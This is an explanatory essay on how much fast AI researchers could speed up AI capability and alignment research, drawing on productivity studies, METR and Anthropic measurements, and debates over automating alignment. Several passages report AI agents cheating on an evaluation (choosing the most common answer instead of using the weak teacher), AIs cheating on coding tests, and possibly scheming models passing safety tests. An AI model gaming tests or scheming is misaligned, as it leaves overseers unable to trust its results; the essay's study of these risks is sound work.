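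Newman withdrew part of his objection. He had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to mean an AI that excels at the work of people with that job title, but the forecasters meant one that can do practically everything involved in improving AI. He accepted that the remaining activities wouldn't hold back such an AI, though he thought it might take longer to build. He still found the largest speed-ups hard to believe when the supplies of computing power, data and human experts stay nearly fixed.

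Greenblatt thinks that much better judgment could make the same computing more than 100 times as useful. He guesses that a typical employee of an AI company uses computing about a tenth as effectively as the best employee. An AI that surpassed the best employee by that tenfold gap twice over would use computing 10 × 10, or 100, times as effectively as the best employee. This gain comes from better thinking, so an AI that matched the best employee and only thought faster would have to get the same benefit from extra thinking time.

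### Three imaginary companies

To estimate how much fast researchers could do with fixed computing, Greenblatt compares three imaginary companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. Each has the same total computing, equal to running 10 million H100s, a common AI chip, for a year:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
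| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mix at a leading AI company | Level of the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

Greenblatt compares NormalCorp, a future AI company staffed by people, with AutomatedCorp, which represents the same company with AI researchers who think 50 times as fast. Each calendar year gives these researchers 50 years of subjective time, so the company's chips would seem to them to run 50 times slower. Greenblatt represents this by giving them a fiftieth as many chips.

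Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If speeding researchers up helps about as much as slowing them down hurts, AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. His best guess is 20 times.

He accounts for extra staff helping less in a large company. In his calculation, going from 800 people to 4,000 multiplies useful labor by 5^0.7, or 3.1, and going from 4,000 to 200,000 multiplies it by 50^0.3, or 3.2.

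The symmetry between slowing down and speeding up is harder to defend. In the two-input formula with equal weights, it holds only if ρ is 0, when thinking 50 times slower or faster changes progress by a factor of 7.1 either way. If ρ is −0.2, thinking 50 times slower makes progress 10 times slower, but thinking 50 times faster makes it only 4.9 times faster. If ρ is −1, progress becomes 25.5 times slower or 1.96 times faster. Someone can therefore expect SlowCorp to achieve almost nothing and still expect only a modest gain for AutomatedCorp.

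Greenblatt considers a similar objection that uses a wheat farm as an analogy. The farm would grow much less with a hundredth of its usual water, but not much more with a hundred times as much. He doubts that AI companies happen to be at such a balance point, because the computing used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and has remained useful. He also imagines aliens who think 50 times slower than people. They could ask whether reaching human speed would help them much, so he sees no reason to assume that the gains stop at human speed.

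One commenter replied that the real limit is the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, which didn't grow along with total computing power. Researchers might never have developed reasoning models by experimenting on the small language models of 2019, because those models weren't capable enough for the methods to show any effect.

Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher but uses methods suited to companies with far fewer. A company that had always had so many chips and so little time would have automated much more of its work. Some of SlowCorp's handicap therefore comes from the sudden change and is little evidence of the value of speed. AutomatedCorp would have decades of subjective time to adapt, but only one chip per researcher, compared with NormalCorp's 2,500.

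### How far judgment can stretch computing

Small-scale tests can measure how much computing power good judgment saves. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 AI models up to eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as choosing training data. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments on a single chip. Each run could use up to 40 hours of chip time. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

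Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.4. Because the chip ran one experiment at a time, the model also needed less than half as much experiment time to reach the same score. But frontier research often lacks the quick, reliable scores these problems had. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the earlier model Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. The drop could be chance, since there were only four problems, and the experts had worked with the scores visible.

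The figure of 2.3 reflects better choices rather than faster thinking. Another test comes closer to measuring speed because it made Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, as a faster mind would. The model had to keep working until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to predict results, decide when to abandon a failing experiment and search the literature more widely. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

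More reasoning seems to help strong models predict which ideas will work. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models predict the effects of 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs. Opus 5.5's predictions had an *R*² of 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting, meaning that they shared 35 percent of their variation with the actual results, and 0.49 at its highest. Under a simple statistical model, the idea predicted to be best has, on average, √*R*² times the actual best idea's advantage over an average idea. The extra reasoning would therefore raise the expected advantage from 59 to 70 percent of the maximum. Perfect predictions would increase it only by a further factor of 1.4, unless the AI also had better ideas to choose from.

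In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested how much time such predictions save. At each step, their research agent wrote 15 candidate programs and a language model chose one to run. The agent then took 14.9 hours to reach the average score it otherwise reached in 24, making it 1.6 times as fast. Choosing took about 40 minutes of a 24-hour run. A model that chose equally well but instantly would have saved little more time, because most of the saving came from not running worse candidates.

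Short experiments improved the choices further. When the model could run pilot tests of up to five minutes before choosing, the agent's final score rose from 0.711 to 0.729, even though the pilots used some of its 24 hours. In separate tests with pairs of candidates, three leading models picked the better one 65 to 67 percent of the time by reasoning alone, and 69 percent when one model weighed the reasoning of all three. Five minutes of pilot tests raised the figure to 79 percent, and four hours raised it to 84 percent.

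## What speed-ups have been measured among programmers and AI researchers?

AI companies now use AI in much of their own research, so their records show what happens when one part of the work gets much faster. People still did much of the thinking, so the recorded speed-ups may be smaller than those from AI that could do all the thinking.

Anthropic has published some of the largest figures. *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day into its shared codebase as they had before 2025. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of that code. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

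In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model at the time, as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In April, it judged that AI's effect on the overall pace of its progress was still "well short of" a doubling.

### Code review and low-value work

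Part of the gain disappears after the code is written. Anthropic reports that human code review, in which an engineer reads a proposed change before it is added to the codebase, has become a bottleneck. Suppose an engineer takes eight hours to write a change and a colleague spends one hour reviewing it. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the change takes two hours instead of nine, so the whole job is 4.5 times as fast even though the writing is eight times as fast. Reviewers may also have eight times as many changes to read, which creates a queue.

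Code review is thought-bound, so a faster reviewer would shorten it. Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed change, and the company estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website. They would have missed the rest, so Anthropic still has reason to keep human reviewers.

AI also leads people to do work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

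MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes another study with a similar pattern, in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code, but the amount of new software they released didn't increase as much.

### Four ways to measure the gain

Ryan Greenblatt objected that Anthropic hadn't made clear what "four times" meant. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he distinguishes four measures that can give very different results.

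Suppose a researcher used to spend half of a 40-hour week coding. AI now writes 90 percent of the code and makes coding eight times as fast, but doesn't help with anything else. The researcher still spends half the week coding, and the value of the week's work is the geometric average of the code and everything else.

| Measure | Question | Answer in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done by AI | How much of the work did AI do? | 90% of the code |
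| Speed on last week's tasks | How much longer would the same tasks have taken without AI? | 4.5 times as long |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times as many staff would the company need to do equally well without AI? | 4.4 times |
| Serial labor acceleration | How many times as fast would the same staff have to work to do equally well without AI? | 2.8 times |

The second answer is 4.5 because 20 hours of coding with AI would have taken 160 hours by hand, and the other 20 hours wouldn't have changed. But without AI the researcher would have written less code and spent the time on something more valuable, so the real gain is smaller. The parallel figure exceeds the serial one because ten people rarely achieve ten times as much as one. (It uses Greenblatt's earlier assumption that useful labor grows as the number of staff to the power 0.7.)

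Serial labor acceleration is the most relevant measure here because it measures AI's help by how much faster people would have to do everything, including thinking, typing and meetings, to get the same benefit without AI.

Anthropic asked its staff about projects they would have worked on even without AI, which should have excluded low-value extra work. But the evaluation group METR suspects that respondents think of the tasks they actually did with AI. If so, a researcher in this example might report a gain of more than 4x when their serial labor acceleration is less than 3x.

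### METR's studies of programmers

People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

The trial tested tools from early 2025, which are now long out of date. METR began a second trial that August with 57 programmers, including 10 from the first. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the returning programmers and 4 percent for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero.

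METR considers even these results unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most. Some programmers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

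METR has since tried other methods, including having a language model estimate how long tasks would have taken seven of its staff without AI. The estimates suggested that they finished the tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster with AI. METR (2026) treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain, since they cover only tasks done with AI.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed can rise more than value when AI helps with tasks that matter little, such as building an interactive data display that a project hardly needs. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may not be typical. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, possibly because they knew about the 2025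 trial.

Two recent studies compared AI models with each other rather than with working without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours trying to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

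The other comparison comes from June 2026, when a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks and developers had to go back to an older model, mostly Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard found that the switch barely changed how much work they merged, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026).

Both results may be right. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the developers lost less than the METR comparison suggests. METR also measured progress on a single task with an immediate score, while merged work must pass review.

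### From faster staff to faster progress

Greenblatt estimated how much a given serial labor acceleration speeds up AI progress. He starts with the research that makes AI software better:

research progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

This is a weighted geometric average, so it doesn't include the hard ceiling on progress that some writers expect from fixed computing power. With the same computing power, staff who work four times as fast make research progress about 2.15 times as fast.

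Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to this research. The other third comes from using more computing power to train models, which faster staff don't provide. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75 times as fast ((2/3) × 2.15 + 1/3).

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also finds it somewhat plausible that labor's exponent is as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7, which makes a large difference:

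| Serial labor acceleration | Research progress | Overall AI progress | Overall progress if labor's exponent is 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.09–1.24 |
| 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.44 | 1.21–1.60 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 1.34–2.09 |
| 5.3 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.43–2.48 |
| 10 | 3.55 | 2.70 | 1.66–3.67 |

Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic's staff were working as if they were four times as fast. In April 2026 he guessed, with low confidence, that they were working as if they were about 1.55 times as fast. By his formula, that would speed up overall progress by only 18 percent.

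Greenblatt also disputed Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. If the observed gain was fourfold, labor would have to speed up by a factor of about 40. Under Greenblatt's formula, the factor is only 5.3, or about 21 with the lowest exponent he considers plausible.

### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated the acceleration from Anthropic's code figure instead of from people's impressions. Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps only with coding. If research output is the geometric mean of coding and other work, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.83, times the research output.

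The answer changes surprisingly little if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other:

| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researchers' acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

When the elasticity is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers shift time from coding to that work. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast. When the elasticity is high, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up would explain the same amount of code.

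Kwa uses the same reasoning to argue against strict complementarity (an elasticity of zero), where every piece of research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double their other work, by spending the whole week on it instead of half. They would then need at most twice as much code as before, not eight times as much. Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff still spend more than 17 percent of their time coding, which implies an elasticity of at least 0.5.

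AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code. Allowing for that lowers the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66, and Kwa settles on about 2.5.

All of this assumes that a line of the new code is as useful as a line of the old, but AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, Kwa's estimate falls to about two. Kwa replies that output rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times by mid-2026. AI was already writing most of the code by late 2025, so longer code probably explains little of the later rise.

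Researchers may also write code that is barely useful, such as a program that displays how a project's tasks depend on each other, or spend too much time coding with AI because they enjoy it. Either habit would also weaken the argument against strict complementarity, because researchers could then merge eight times as much code without needing the extra code.

Kwa's colleague Nate Rush gives these problems more weight. Rush suggests that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's simplest formula then gives an acceleration of √2.5, or about 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess. The estimate therefore depends far more on how much of the code is judged useful than on the choice of elasticity.

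Kwa's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement that progress had not nearly doubled, because overall progress speeds up less than researchers' work does. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers who work 2.5 times as fast speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.44. Kwa estimates that doubling research progress alone would take an acceleration of about 3.5 times. Greenblatt's figure is higher, at 5.3, because it is for doubling all AI progress, including the third that comes from larger training runs.

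### Anthropic's pace in late 2026

These spring estimates are already out of date. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR, which had access to a private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

METR staff then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

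The evidence METR could publish for this estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. The speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

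In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates that if overall progress has doubled, researchers must be working as if they were about ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. She calculates that the research itself must be going two to three times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the gain. She gives labor and computing power equal weight, so she squares those figures to get a labor acceleration of four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten because researchers who find the easy improvements sooner have to work harder for the next ones.

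Greenblatt's exponents give a lower figure. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone makes overall progress 1.8 times as fast, which requires a labor acceleration of about 4.2. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress corresponds to a labor acceleration of 1.7 to 9.3.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff now informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If that were their serial labor acceleration, overall progress would be almost three times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, near the top of METR's range. But the staff may again be reporting how much faster they finish their current tasks.

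## How much of alignment research could fast humanlike AIs speed up?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and to find out whether they do. If AI speeds up AI progress, alignment research has less calendar time to keep up. Most of it happens on computers, like other AI research, but some of it has to wait for long training runs, people's judgments or events in the world. The table divides alignment research by what sets its pace, assuming the researchers are AIs that think a hundred times as fast as people. Frontier models are the largest and most capable ones.

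| Kind of research | Example | What sets its pace | Assumed speed-up | Assumed share of time, few frontier experiments | Assumed share of time, many frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and concepts | Defining what makes a system an agent | Thinking | 100 | 40% | 40% |
| Experiments on small models | Training a small model to be more honest | Thinking and short training runs | 10 | 45% | 20% |
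| Experiments on frontier models | Trying a new way to train a company's largest model | Long training runs | 1 | 5% | 30% |
| Human judgments and data | Rating research proposals | Reading and discussion | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Evidence from deployment | Seeing how a released model treats its users | Calendar time | 1 | 5% | 5% |

The shares and speed-ups are assumptions, because nobody has measured them. Each share is a fraction of the total time the work takes at human speed, with the steps done one after another. The bottom three rows contain only waiting. If frontier experiments take 5 percent of the time, the faster researchers need 0.40/100 + 0.45/10 + 0.15, or about 0.20 of the original time, so the work goes 5.0 times as fast. If frontier experiments take 30 percent, they need 0.42 of the original time, and the work goes only 2.4 times as fast. Even if theory and small experiments took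 no time, the work would go only 6.7 times as fast in the first case and 2.5 times as fast in the second.

The tenfold figure for small experiments depends on how long the training runs take. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), each run took about half an hour on one chip. If a researcher thinks for eight hours between such runs, thinking a hundred times faster would make the work go about 15 times as fast. With two-hour runs, it would go only 4.8 times as fast.

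How much of alignment research consists of frontier experiments depends on what causes misalignment. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than research on making AI more capable. But he also considers the possibility that ordinary pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, produces models that scheme, meaning they secretly pursue their own goals. Researchers might then have to try many kinds of pre-training, which could quickly require a lot of computing power.

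### The weak-supervision experiment

People may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a small version of this problem, in which a strong model trains on examples that a weaker model has labeled, often wrongly. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

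Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap between the models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent in five days. Together, the copies worked for 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

The result is impressive, but it doesn't show how much faster the agents were than the two researchers. The researchers stopped at 23 percent, so nobody knows how long they would have needed to reach 97 percent. If they worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

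Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle do months of human research in hours. That would work only if the agents didn't need to learn much from each other's results. A training run took up to two hours, so agents with four hours might see only two rounds of results. More agents also didn't automatically bring more ideas. When all nine agents started without separate directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached less than three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

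People had also chosen the problem and the scoring. The problem Anthropic picked had a single objective score, which made it unusually easy to automate. Most alignment problems don't have one. Some agents still cheated. On a set of math problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right, and had the strong model choose it without using the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues caught and disqualified such entries, but they hadn't predicted any of the tricks. They conclude that designing good evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck, instead of coming up with ideas and testing them.

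The methods also worked less well in other settings. The best one recovered 94 percent of the gap on math problems but 47 percent on coding problems. Another worked on math but made performance on coding worse. Wen and colleagues then tried only one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the model by half a point, which could have been chance, though they suspect that they set up the test badly. If small-model results often fail to carry over, researchers will have to repeat more of their experiments on frontier models, and the speed-up will be closer to the lower figure calculated above.

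*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes a later test with Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce known faults, such as deception and flattery, without making the model less capable. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't help. But the comparison favored the agents, because they could test and revise their methods many times, while each researcher's idea was tested only once.

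### Judging which research is worth doing

Anthropic suggests that an AI might compensate for a lack of "research taste" by trying many ideas. This can work when experiments take little time and compute. If a run takes half an hour, an AI that can't tell which of two proposals is better can test both. If each test needs a frontier model, or if no score shows which proposal worked, the AI has to rely on its own judgment.

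Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well AI models make such choices. Ten alignment and safety researchers rated 135 research proposals that Claude had written. The team then picked 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had rated one clearly higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's preference 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Almost all the other models scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

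With so few pairs, Fable 5's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. It agreed with the researchers on 69 percent of the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies that it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the other 18. On those 18, the models seem to have given too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, which the rating instructions told them not to do. Part of the gap may therefore come from a tendency that developers could correct.

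The researchers themselves agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before they discussed the proposals. The 77 percent applies only to the clearest cases. A model that matched their judgments perfectly might still choose poor research, because nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded.

Extra thinking may help somewhat. In Baig and colleagues' tests, Fable 5 scored 48 percent at its lowest reasoning setting and 60 percent at its highest, and it was the only model that improved with more reasoning in both versions of the test. Anthropic found a better result on smaller decisions. It took 129 moments when a researcher's investigation had gone off course and asked models for the next step. Another copy of Claude preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time. But Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher did badly, so the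 figure doesn't show that the model has better judgment than researchers overall.

If AI can't yet make these judgments, people have to make them, which is slow. In Baig and colleagues' study, the researchers spent two and a half hours rating and discussing each set of 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. At that rate, one person could judge 48 proposals in an eight-hour day. If fast AIs wrote 1,000 proposals a day, 21 people would have to work full time to judge each one once.

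### Carlsmith's plan and its critics

Carlsmith proposes starting with the research that people can check. His goal is an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He divides research by how people evaluate it. They can measure the success of some work with a number, as in the weak-supervision experiment. In ordinary science, experiments and mathematics eventually settle most disputes. People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it, as they do in philosophy.

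Much of alignment research resembles ordinary science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating that part. AIs could then do a great deal of it and use the results to find better ways of checking conceptual work. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can use the model to reach those results. If a supervision method passes many tests like this, people have more reason to trust it on questions whose answers nobody knows.

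In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) thinks the main bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which of them matter. AI can suggest ways to make a worry precise, but he doubted that it would be able to judge those suggestions within 18 months. If he is right, faster experiments will mostly create more work for the few people with good judgment.

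One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that even ordinary science depends on insights that are hard to train for. For example, two experiments may give different values for the same quantity, and repeating them won't help if one is really measuring something else. Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests this explanation, an experiment can probably test it. The commenter responded that people can check a flaw that an AI points out, but not its assurance that there are no others. Carlsmith answered that the same difficulty would slow other research, so companies would have a strong commercial reason to solve it.

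In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute worry about mistakes that look convincing. Even an AI that isn't scheming learns partly from human approval, so its remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment research they might come to light only after a company has released a dangerous AI.

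They also warn that many studies can share the same flaw. Suppose people think an AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and they run ten tests that a safe AI always passes and a dangerous one passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the AI passes all ten, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the tests share a false assumption that would let any AI pass them all, the chance that it is dangerous is about 9 percent. A fast AI could run a million more tests of the same kind, and the figure would still be about 9 percent. To lower it further, the AI would have to find a test that doesn't depend on the assumption, or show that the assumption is true.

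Bowkis and colleagues propose checking AI researchers against finished projects that are too recent to be in their training data. This is easier than Carlsmith's string theory test, because nobody has to train a special model. But if a project's published conclusion is wrong, the check will reward an AI for repeating the mistake.

People also need to trust the AIs before handing alignment research over to them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that an AI able to solve the hardest version of the alignment problem would itself be too dangerous to trust, according to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*. Carlsmith replies that the AI needs only to match top human experts, not to be superintelligent. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the day were scheming, and he expected expert-level AI to be fairly similar to them if it arrived soon. If people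 weren't sure whether an AI was scheming, they could still restrict it to work they can check thoroughly, though Carlsmith considers it very dangerous to rely on an AI known to be scheming.

Fast AIs can't fully remove the time people need to decide whether to trust them, because people can't simply accept the AIs' own assurances. If alignment would take human researchers ten years, and they need one year to decide whether to rely on AI researchers, the speed-up can't exceed ten times, however fast the AIs think afterward. In the plan Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps assess the next, so people would have to make this decision again for every new model.

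### Research that needs many years in a row

Some problems may need one line of thought that continues for decades. Soares gives an example in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are separate five-year projects, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 are four problems that take 25 years each, because every step depends on the one before. With 184 people, the job takes 25 years, and adding another thousand people wouldn't shorten it.

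Soares therefore objects to researchers who advance AI's capabilities and justify it by the alignment research they do along the way. If dangerous AI is 26 years off and their work brings it two years closer, the problems that take 25 years will be unfinished when it arrives, even if the researchers have completed all 900 years of the other work.

Faster thinking could change this more than adding more AIs could. A million AIs that think at human speed would still take 25 years to finish the long problems, but four AIs that think a hundred times as fast could finish them in three months. Sped-up human-level AI therefore has its clearest advantage over a larger staff in theoretical work.

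This assumes that the 25 years are all thinking. Soares expects the long problems to be mostly theoretical, but one commenter replied that people reason badly from first principles and need feedback from experiments. If a quarter of the 25 years were spent waiting for experiments, the fast AIs would take 6.4 years instead of three months.

Soares also thinks a field sometimes needs a new generation of researchers, who are young enough to replace the flawed concepts they learn from the last one. Fast AIs might not reproduce this by thinking longer. A fresh copy of a model doesn't remember the old project, but it has the same training and may be drawn to the same ideas. To get a different outlook, developers might have to train a new model, which takes computing time. Any research the fast AIs produced in three months would also be conceptual, the hardest kind for people to check.

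Another commenter doubts that a complete theory is necessary. Practical methods might be good enough to align human-level AI, which could then help develop methods for the next, more capable system. This works only if the methods always stay ahead of the systems, which the commenter expects to require an agreement not to build AI more powerful than people know how to align.

### Does capability research speed up more?

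The same fast AIs could also do capability research, which makes AI able to do more. Suppose that at human speed, alignment research needs ten more years and dangerous AI is eight years away, so alignment comes two years too late. Both fields then get AI researchers who think a hundred times as fast. By the earlier calculation, alignment research goes 5.0 or 2.4 times as fast and takes 2.0 or 4.2 years:

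| Speed-up of capability research | Time until dangerous AI | Alignment research 5.0 times as fast | Alignment research 2.4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 years | Ready 2 years early | 3 months late |
| 4 | 2.0 years | Ready just in time | 2.2 years late |
| 10 | 0.8 years | 1.2 years late | 3.4 years late |

The numbers are illustrative, but factors of 2 to 10 match the range that the two-input formula gives for AI research with a hundred times as much thinking and fixed computing power. In this example, alignment has to speed up at least 1.25 times as much as capability research to come first. If both went ten times as fast, alignment would be ten weeks late instead of two years. Developers might find it easier to pause for ten weeks than for two years, but governments would have less than ten months to notice the danger and respond.

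The main reason to expect capability research to speed up more is that its results are easier to measure. A company can train a model, test it and see at once whether it does better. Failures also matter less, since the company can try again after a bad training run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety research may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. In the LessWrong discussion, Carlsmith called it "very possible" that capability research is inherently easier to automate.

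*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times as fast before safety research does. Its author scored five areas of capability research and five of safety research on seven factors, then added up the weighted scores. The author expects roughly the same conclusion for any speed-up between 2 and 30 times. The scores and weights are personal judgments, so the forecast is more one person's careful opinion than independent evidence.

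However, alignment experiments are often smaller than capability experiments, so a shortage of chips could slow capability research more, as long as most alignment work stays on small models. Some problems with checking AIs' work affect both fields. An AI that cheats on coding tests can waste a capability team's time too, so companies will pay to prevent that.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up in step with AI's abilities. Some forecasters rely on that assumption when they expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If much of the work waits for human judgment or for trust, little of it would fit into those months.

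*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become better aligned by several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Its graphs show the writer's impressions rather than measured data.

Developers can also influence which field speeds up more, since they decide how many AI researchers and chips each gets. A company could put its first fast AIs to work on alignment and hold back on capability research until alignment research caught up. Carlsmith thinks such restraint remains extremely important even if alignment research can be automated, and he worries that the least cautious developers won't show it.
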